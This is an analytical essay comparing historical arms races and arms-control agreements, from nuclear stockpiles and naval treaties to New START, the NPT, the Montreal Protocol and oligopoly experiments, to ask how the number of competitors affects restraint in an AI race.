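The Department of Energy has published the size of the American stockpile for each year of this period. The table also shows how much the stockpile grew each year, after retirements, and its total explosive power in megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT).

| Year | Warheads | Added in the year | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
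| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 37 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 120 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 139 | 35 |
| 1952 | 841 | 403 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 328 | 73 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 534 | 339 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 719 | 2,880 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 1,270 | 9,189 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 1,851 | 17,546 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 1,802 | 17,304 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 4,953 | 19,055 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 6,340 | 20,491 |

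The US warhead stock was more than a hundred times as large in 1960 as in 1949, but it did not jump immediately after the Soviet test. The United States added about as many warheads in each of 1950 and 1951 as in 1949, and annual additions rose sharply only in 1952. Part of the delay arose because new plants take years to build. The last column shows the effect of the hydrogen bomb, with explosive power rising more than eightfold between 1954 and 1955.

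The Korean War, rather than the Soviet bomb, may explain the growth. On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's new capability. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, called for a large military build-up, but Truman did not approve the money until after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. In October he agreed to expand the nuclear plants at a cost of $1.4 billion, as much as all the plants the Manhattan Project built during the Second World War had cost. In a 1980 essay on the Korean War, Jervis argued that the United States would not have rearmed on such a scale without the war.

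Domestic pressure then pushed the targets higher. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, describe how Congress and the armed forces demanded more production in the summer of 1951. That October the Joint Chiefs drew up a proposal for 50 percent more plutonium and 150 percent more enriched uranium than the expanded plants were due to make, according to State Department records. An influential senator had asked for such an increase.

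The large American lead had no visible calming effect. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who specialise in estimating nuclear arsenals, put the Soviet stock at about 200 warheads in 1955 and 1,600 in 1960. The United States had about 12 times as many in both years. Its stock kept growing until 1967, when it reached 31,255, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Leaders may have cared less about the number of warheads than about whether enough would survive a surprise attack, and in the late 1950s many people in Washington thought too few would.

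### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. It launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The following month the Gaither committee, a panel appointed by President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets could soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. Some intelligence estimates in 1958 put the Soviet force at several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

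Khrushchev was bluffing about the Soviet Union's missile strength. The country had decided against building its first, clumsy type of missile in large numbers, and had only about four ready for use in 1961. That September, after new satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, American intelligence lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected little growth in the coming months. In October, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the United States was far ahead.

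The United States had raced against a rival that was hardly running, much as it had during the war with Germany. This time it learned the truth early enough to change its plans, because most of its missiles did not yet exist. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these totals for American ICBMs:

| 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 60 | 213 | 627 |

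The American missile force grew tenfold in the two years after the missile gap disappeared, and later passed 1,000 missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam writes that White House advisers told President Kennedy 450 missiles would be enough. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed, but planned for about 1,000 because he thought Congress would not tolerate fewer.

This is the best evidence for momentum in the American cases. Kennedy had promised in the 1960 election to close the gap, the Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got, and companies already had contracts. There may also have been a strategic reason. Missiles in concrete silos were harder to destroy than bombers on runways, so replacing bombers with missiles could make sense even against a weak rival. That would justify some new missiles, but not twice as many as the advisers considered sufficient.

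The discovery was also evidence of Soviet intentions, which the government largely ignored. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the years around 1960 were the only time when the Soviets could have gained the ability to disarm the United States, and they had not tried. To Ellsberg, this disproved the assumption that they were bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The Soviets now knew that the Americans could see how weak they were. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his lack of ICBMs, and the Soviets built up their ICBM force later in the decade.

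### A rival that left and was not believed

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the stocks destroyed. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, although his government believed it had its own programme. Advisers had told Nixon that biological weapons were unpredictable and added little to what nuclear weapons could already do. Improving them would mainly have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

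The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the states responsible for looking after the treaty, was expanding its secret programme at the same time. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but used new genetic engineering methods to develop weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later reported that it had employed more than 30,000 people at its peak.

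In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had violated the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

If the number of rivals had been decisive, the departure of the only other large programme should have calmed the Soviet one. There are several explanations for why it grew instead:

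- Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating. The convention provided no inspections that could have shown otherwise.
- American intelligence may have strengthened this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed the Soviets false reports of a continuing secret programme.
- Leading Soviet biologists had a professional interest. Research in genetics had suffered for decades under Stalin and his successors, and military work offered money, equipment and protection.
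- A secret arsenal could be worth more once the other side had none.

The first two of these are mistakes about the rival, the third is institutional momentum, and the last is opportunism. Historians cannot say how much each contributed, but better information might have helped only with the mistakes.

The United States closed a weapons programme that had lasted 26 years, even though it feared a rival that had not given up its own. It could do so because it thought the weapon was of little use. Governments are unlikely to think the same of superintelligence, which advocates of a race expect to be more useful than any other weapon.

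### The race to the Moon

A rival's victory did end the Soviet programme to land cosmonauts on the Moon. It was not a weapons programme, but the same ministries and design bureaus built missiles, and it competed with military needs for money.

In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing astronauts on the Moon. The Soviet leadership did not approve its own Moon landing until August 1964, and it divided the work among designers who disliked one another. Sergei Korolev, the most important of them, died in January 1966. The Soviet N1 rocket failed in February 1969 and again on 3 July, when it destroyed its launch pad. Two American astronauts walked on the Moon on 20 July.

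The Soviet government did not stop immediately. It publicly denied that it had been racing and shifted its attention to space stations, but engineers continued working on the N1 rocket and planned longer stays on the Moon. Two more launches failed, in 1971 and 1972. In May 1974 the government dismissed the head of the design bureau, and his successor suspended work on the N1 although two more rockets were almost ready. The N1 was formally cancelled in 1976.

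So even here the N1 programme continued for almost five years after losing the race. All four launches had failed, which could have led to the cancellation of any rocket, and the new head of the bureau had long opposed the N1's design. Losing the race probably contributed mainly by removing the political reason to pay for further attempts.

The United States, which won the race to the Moon, slowed down sooner. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, when most of the construction was complete. The agency cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970, and the last crew returned in December 1972. Contractors, astronauts and politicians from the districts that built the hardware had reasons to continue, but they could not keep the programme at its earlier size once the United States had won.

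The race to the Moon was easier to end than a nuclear arms race for two reasons. Only one country could get there first, so after the American landing in July 1969 neither side could gain much by hurrying. The Soviet Union also lost prestige but not security, whereas a country that fell behind in warheads feared for its survival. A nuclear arms race also had no finish line, because no number of warheads would let either side declare it over.

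### Number, closeness and momentum

The governments in these cases mostly had one serious rival, real or imagined, and went from one rival to none or from none to one. The cases are therefore little help in judging whether five competitors are more dangerous than two. But economic models of AI races generally predict the largest improvement when the last rival leaves, and that prediction held in only some of these cases. The American bomb programme shrank after Japan's surrender, and Apollo shrank once victory was near. However, the wartime bomb project did not slow down when Germany withdrew, and the Soviet biological programme expanded after the American one closed.

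The perceived closeness of a rival explains more, especially why programmes began. American leaders hurried in 1942 and again after Sputnik because they thought they were level or behind, and relaxed in 1946 because they expected a long monopoly. They misjudged the rival both times they hurried, so their beliefs influenced them more than the actual gap did. Closeness does not explain why the United States built so many warheads in the 1950s, or why it kept adding missiles after 1961, when it knew it was ahead. Momentum is a plausible explanation for both, but so is the wish to deter a large Soviet army in Europe. A lead over the Soviet nuclear programme might not have been enough for that.

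Readers may also overestimate how long such programmes last, because historians write more about the ones that produced weapons. Sweden, for example, worked towards a bomb after the war but gave up in the 1960s, although the Soviet Union was still a powerful neighbour. Nixon's decision also shows that leaders can close an established programme when they no longer think it makes their country safer.

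A government AI programme's behaviour would depend largely on whether its leaders thought the race could be won for good. If they expected superintelligence to give one country a permanent advantage, the contest would have a single winner, like the Moon race. But the loser would have much more at stake than the Soviet Union had in 1969, and might try to stop the winner instead of quietly turning to something else. If AI gave only temporary advantages, governments could keep competing as they did over warheads, with each new model becoming a reason to build the next.

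## How the number of parties affected past arms limits and arms races

The number of governments involved varies more across past attempts to limit arms than across those weapons programmes. Some attempts were between two governments, five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and more than 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If small numbers made restraint much easier, pairs of governments should have reached agreements more readily than larger groups and kept them longer.

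### Two navies

In 1898 Germany passed the first of five laws to build a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, thought a fleet smaller than the Royal Navy could still deter Britain from war if defeating it would leave Britain exposed to other navies. The British, who imported much of their food by sea, saw the fleet as a threat to their survival and built ships faster.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a new type of battleship that made its naval race with Germany closer. The ship was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that Britain's large lead in older ships mattered much less. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. The British government was divided in 1909 over whether to order four ships or six, and ended up ordering eight. By 1914 Germany had the second-largest navy in the world, but it was about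 40 percent smaller than Britain's.

The two governments tried to end the race in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Britain refused because its neutrality might have allowed Germany to defeat France. Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, later proposed a year in which neither country would start building a battleship, but Germany declined.

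Only Britain and Germany were negotiating, but what each asked for depended on its relations with other countries. Other countries also helped to ease the naval race. From 1912 Germany spent more on its army because it feared a land war against France and Russia, and in 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a British lead of about 16 battleships to ten. The competition had moved to armies by the time war broke out in 1914.

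Britain and Germany signed a naval agreement in June 1935, after only two weeks of talks, that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of British tonnage. Britain could move so fast partly because it left France out, even though the agreement set aside limits that the Treaty of Versailles had placed on Germany. Germany reported that its new battleship Bismarck weighed 35,000 tons, when it weighed more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

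### American and Soviet limits

The United States and the Soviet Union kept some of their agreements for much longer. They signed two in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, each could have two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. Two years later they cut this to one site each. Without such a limit, each side would have needed more missiles to get through the other's defences.

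*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating a limit: to disarm, to stabilize the military balance, and to gain an advantage. The Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Two governments can sign the same limit for different reasons, and one that signed for advantage may want to leave once the advantage is gone.

The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years without limiting how many warheads each missile carried. By 1975 the United States had gone from one warhead to three on each of 550 land-based missiles, for a total of 1,650, without adding launchers. The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles. An agreement that limited only the number of AI chips would leave a similar gap, because developers could work on getting more out of each chip.

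The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 because the United States wanted to defend itself against missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had never been a party. The treaty had already survived cheating by the Soviet Union, which admitted in 1989 that the large radar it had built near Krasnoyarsk broke the rules.

An increase from two parties to five delayed a later treaty, START, but did not stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union broke up five months later, leaving such weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four joined the United States as parties, and the treaty took effect in December 1994. However, three of the five were leaving the arms race, since Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had by then agreed to give up the weapons on their territory.

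New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last of these limits. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps.

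The American government accused Russia of violating the treaty by blocking inspections, but never of exceeding the numerical limits, according to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report published by WHEE. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence could check the numbers without Russian help. Meanwhile, Russia developed weapons that the treaty did not cover, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

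### China and the end of New START

The day before New START expired on 5 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was now impossible without China. Tandon (2026) reports in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. China's government refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage because its forces are so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Abigail Hall of the Independent Institute, an American think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that arms control is much more complicated with several powers than with two.

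Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550 and China has 600, the United States wants 2,150. Russia then wants 2,150 too, so the United States wants 2,750. No limit can satisfy both the United States and Russia unless China has no warheads, whereas any equal limit would satisfy two powers that only wanted to match each other.

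The difficulty disappears if governments consider how many of their weapons would survive an attack instead of comparing totals. China's arsenal also did not prevent the old limits from continuing for a while. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep them for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. If China added 100 warheads a year, it would need more than nine years to go from 600 to 1,550. The prospect of a larger Chinese arsenal is therefore a weak reason to reject one more year of the two-party treaty, though it is a reason to want a wider treaty later.

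Hours after New START expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and proposed that experts work on a modernised treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The White House spokeswoman said she knew of no agreement to keep observing the old terms. The two countries did agree to resume high-level military contacts.

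The two governments were holding no talks on a replacement when the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Russian newspaper's source saw no point in Moscow making further proposals under the circumstances. In July, a Russian envoy to the UN had blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", presumably the ability to put stored warheads back on missiles. Sputnik, which is owned by the Russian state, reported the claim in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

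China did discuss nuclear risks in November, when Xi met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the danger (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). But they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The three governments agreed on a statement of principle at a time when two of them could not extend a limit they already had.

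### Five navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began another expensive race to build battleships. They ended it in February 1922 by signing the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limited the five navies' total tonnage in battleships and battlecruisers to a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, in that order, and set separate limits for aircraft carriers.

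| | Ratio | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.75 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.75 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five governments scrapped many ships, including some still under construction, and mostly stopped building battleships for ten years.

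The United States could afford to outbuild everyone, so the others had good reason to accept a limit. Japan's delegates wanted a ratio of 7 to 10, but American codebreakers read their telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 6 to 10. In return for Japan accepting the lower ratio, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases across most of the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer near home.

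Coe and Vaynman show that the treaty needed no inspectors because the governments could rely on spies and newspapers. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and American officials thought them "easy to count and difficult to hide". The same governments reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to warplanes and conscripts could quickly become soldiers. Inspections might have solved this, but the British Admiralty feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material were. Outsiders can see a large AI data centre, as they could a battleship, but judging how its chips are used is as hard as judging what an aircraft factory produces.

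Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and all five navies began building ships close to the maximum size. Some ships exceeded the limit, including several Japanese and Italian cruisers, and spies could not detect an extra thousand tons on a cruiser as easily as an extra battleship.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers. France and Italy stayed away, leaving only three parties: Britain, the United States and Japan. Britain and the United States, which had the largest navies, were on good terms, but the talks still collapsed after six weeks. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The same three governments agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, but France and Italy did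 not accept them because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused.

In Japan, the London limits strengthened the Fleet Faction, a group of naval officers who opposed the ratios. The faction gained influence as the armed forces came to dominate politics and the army conquered Manchuria. After the United States and Britain refused Japan's request for an equal upper limit for all, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which expired two years later. Japan then began building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

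Japan left the naval treaty because it no longer accepted third place. It would have demanded a higher place even in a treaty with only the United States and Britain. France and Italy made the bargaining over cruisers harder, but they did not end the treaty. McGuire similarly doubts that China would agree to stay second in AI.

### How large groups agreed

Two much larger agreements have lasted longer than any of these. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms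 race.

The inspections did not stop all cheating. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, Libya admitted to one in 2003, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that same year and later tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

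This many countries could agree partly because most had little prospect of building a bomb and gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one. The two superpowers did much of the work the treaty required. They submitted identical drafts in 1967, pressed their allies to join, and offered protection to some that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. In 1975 seven major suppliers of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, began coordinating their export rules.

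Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, fearing that such challenges could make a war between them more likely. France and China, which were among the challengers, joined the NPT only in 1992.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest historical parallel to keeping new competitors out of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not slow their own arms race. The world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from under 40,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. More nuclear powers might have made those years even more dangerous.

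#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the leading producers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and later to end it almost entirely. Every member state of the United Nations has joined.

A few governments mattered more than the rest here too, and the protocol's terms reflected this. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then stopped trading the chemicals with outsiders, so staying out became more expensive each time a large country joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

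The incentives were also unusually favourable. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country had made the cuts alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. The United States therefore had good reason to act whatever others did, whereas a country that slows its AI development alone can't be sure that the benefits will exceed the costs.

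Chemical companies could also develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. Some of these were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce them. There was also serious cheating. After 2012, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The scientists could detect the violation from outside the country, a great advantage that a treaty on AI training would probably lack.

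### What the statistics add

Historians may never agree about a single treaty, so political scientists have also looked for patterns across many disputes. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes with great powers on both sides. Wallace identified arms races by multiplying the growth rates of the two countries' military spending in the years before each dispute. Disputes that followed an arms race led to war far more often than those that did not.

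Critics pointed out that one country arming very fast could produce a high score even if the other was not racing. They also noted that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few wars supplied most of the evidence. When Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the finding with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

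Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. It found a link between arms races and war in all of them, even without the disputed pairs from the world wars. The last row below gives the results for one combination, using Diehl's measure.

| | Disputes | Led to war after an arms race | Led to war without one |
|---|---|---|---|
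| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, disputes after an arms race were about three times as likely to end in war, though nearly three quarters of them did not. Hostile governments tend both to arm and to fight, so this does not prove that the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

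All three studies also begin with a dispute, so they leave out any arms race that deterred one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Its statistical model separates the start of a dispute from its growth into a war. Arms races were linked to a higher chance of both, and the results did not support the idea that they deter conflict. The main doubt is still whether arms races cause conflict, because leaders who expect a war have reason to arm for it, and no data set records what they expected.

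These studies suggest that arms races are dangerous, but they compare pairs of countries, so they cannot show whether a third or fourth rival adds to the danger.

#### Two great powers or several

Research on whole periods addresses that question more directly. Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983) counts wars with great powers on both sides from 1495 to 1975. Eight began between 1815 and 1945, when there were several great powers, and only one after 1945, the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other.

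Waltz could have cited this as evidence for his view that two great powers are safer than several, but there were too few wars to establish it. Eight wars in 130 years is about one every 16 years. If such wars occurred at random at that rate, the 46 years from 1945 to the Soviet collapse would contain one or none about 23 percent of the time. The count treats the Crimean War and the Second World War alike, so it doesn't reflect that the two most destructive wars happened when there were several great powers. But nuclear weapons arrived in the same year as the two superpowers and could explain the peace between them just as well.

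Ted Hopf tried to avoid that problem in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991) by studying Europe long before nuclear weapons. He compared 1495 to 1521, when there were several great powers, with 1521 to 1559, when the Habsburg and Ottoman empires dominated. The amount of warfare was about the same in both periods. Hopf thought the balance between attack and defence explained more than the number of powers, as Jervis would have expected. His study is weak chiefly because it compares only two periods, and scholars can disagree about which states counted as great powers in them.

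#### How rare arms control is

Coe and Vaynman judge arms control of any kind to be extremely rare. The rivalries in their three case studies account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Most of the agreements they found covered weapons that each side could count without the other's help.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to vary in period, weapons and countries, not at random, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often an inspection problem blocks agreements in general. Their mathematical model has only two states, so it does not cover the effect of adding a third.

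### What else differed between the cases

The agreements differ in too many ways to attribute their success or failure to the number of parties:

| Agreement | Parties | Years in force | Main means of checking | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German agreement, 1935 | 2 | 4 | Exchange of information | Hitler renounced it |
| New START | 2 | 15 | Inspections, satellites | The two sides did not renew it |
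| ABM Treaty | 2 | 30 | Satellites | The US wanted missile defences |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 at first | 31 | Inspections | The US accused Russia of cheating |
| Cruiser limits, 1930 | 3 | 6 | Spies, newspapers | Japan wanted equality |
| Washington Treaty | 5 | 13 | Spies, newspapers | Japan wanted equality |
| Montreal Protocol | All UN members | Almost 38 | National reports, air samples | Still in force |
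| NPT | More than 190 | 56 | Inspections | Still in force |

The two largest agreements have lasted longest, but most of their members only had to forgo something they did not have or could replace. The two-party agreements lasted from four to 31 years. To separate the effects of the number of parties, ease of checking, military value of the technology and relations between governments, a researcher would want cases with every combination of these features. Even with only two values per feature, there would be 16. The table has only eight agreements, and the same two rivals signed three of them.

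Negotiations in which the parties stayed the same but the outcome changed are more informative. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear missiles, but in 1972 they agreed on a similar one. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's launchers.

Something similar happened with the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites were not enough to verify the ban. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. They later proposed a sensor at one missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet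 leaders had meanwhile concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections largely to hide incompetence, and the two sides signed in 1987. Although only two parties were involved, they also needed a safe way to check compliance before they could agree.

Better relations could explain the INF Treaty too, since the Cold War was ending. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American policy institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. If so, a treaty's long survival does not prove that the parties complied. The paper also argues that hostile governments are unlikely to limit weapons they consider essential to their goals, which would mean that governments reach agreements mainly when they no longer badly need them. Britain and the United States also fit this pattern when they accepted equal battleship fleets in 1922,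 since they hardly expected to fight each other.

Comparing signed treaties also leaves out the negotiations that failed. About 60 countries met in Geneva in 1932 to reduce their armies, navies and air forces, but the conference ended without an agreement after Germany walked out the following year. Counting such failures would make large groups look less successful, although the Haldane mission and the Baruch Plan would count against small ones.

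Governments also choose whom to invite. Britain left France out in 1935 because it wanted a quick agreement with Germany. In 2026, the American government insisted on bringing China into a treaty that Russia was willing to continue without China. The number of parties may therefore depend on how much governments want an agreement, as well as affecting whether they get one.

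## What experiments and the AI industry show about small groups of competitors

Past arms agreements differed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of the number of parties. In a laboratory, researchers can change that number and keep the other rules the same. Economists have done this since the 1960s with simulated markets, in which volunteers play sellers and keep part of what they earn.

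These markets resemble an AI race because each competitor gains by pressing ahead, but the group does better if everyone holds back. For sellers, pressing ahead means producing more, and if they all do it, the price falls and they all earn less. Economists call it collusion when sellers hold back together. Although collusion hurts customers and pacing is meant to protect people, both depend on members of a group holding back themselves instead of leaving it to others.

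### Sellers who hold back together

Suppose the price of a good is 120 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. The sellers together earn the most, 3,600, if they produce 60 units between them. If each instead chooses the output that suits it best given what the others produce, they end up in the Nash equilibrium:

| Sellers | Total output | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
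| 3 | 90 | 30 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 96 | 24 | 2,304 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Output rises with the number of sellers even if people in larger groups are no more selfish. Researchers therefore compare each group's output with the Nash level for a group of its size and count only output below that level as restraint.

Reinhard Selten's *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973) gives a theory of how large such a group can be. Selten assumed that sellers could sign a binding agreement and asked how many would join. In the example above, a cartel of all the sellers divides earnings of 3,600 equally. If one seller stays out, the others still do best by producing 60 in total. The outsider then produces 30, the price drops to 30, and the outsider earns 900 however many members the cartel has.

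Each member of a full cartel earns 1,200 with three sellers, 900 with four, 720 with five and 600 with six. No seller gains by staying out when there are four or fewer, but with five or more, each would prefer the others to form the cartel without it. Selten treated five as the borderline case and found that a full cartel was very unlikely with six or more.

In this theory the agreement is binding, so nobody cheats, and the cartel fails because too few sellers join. A developer that stayed out of a binding agreement to slow down would similarly gain on those inside it, although its speed would increase a danger it shares with them.

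#### Two, three, four and five

Most experiments have no binding agreement and test whether sellers restrain themselves. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five sellers under the same rules. Participants stayed in the same group for 25 rounds, chose how much to produce in each, and could not talk to each other.

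Pairs colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level, so they showed no restraint on average. Groups of four or five never colluded and typically produced at or above the Nash level. Some of these groups came close to the output at which nobody makes a profit, according to the dataset description for *Two are Few and Four are Many*.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 rounds to test whether larger groups just need more time to learn to cooperate. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and the average output of the groups of four always stayed above the Nash level.

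*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other studies in which pairs colluded more than larger groups, though in one of them the difference between two and three sellers was not significant when the participants were managers. A meta-analysis by Horstmann and colleagues (2018) also found more collusion with two sellers than with three or four.

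Pairs may cooperate because they meet repeatedly and can punish each other. In *Price Competition*, Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy removed that possibility by drawing new groups of two, three or four from twelve bidders in each of ten rounds. The lowest bid in each group won. Bids fell close to the competitive level in groups of three and four, but stayed clearly above it in pairs. So cooperation in pairs does not depend entirely on fear of retaliation by a particular rival.

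#### When size matters less

Large groups sometimes cooperate at least as much as small ones. In experiments by Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams (1994), each participant could keep tokens or put them into a group account that paid every member the same amount. When a token in the group account paid each member 30% of what a kept token was worth, groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as large a share of their tokens as groups of four and ten. The researchers kept that return the same for every group size, whereas in a market a seller's share of the joint profit shrinks as others enter.

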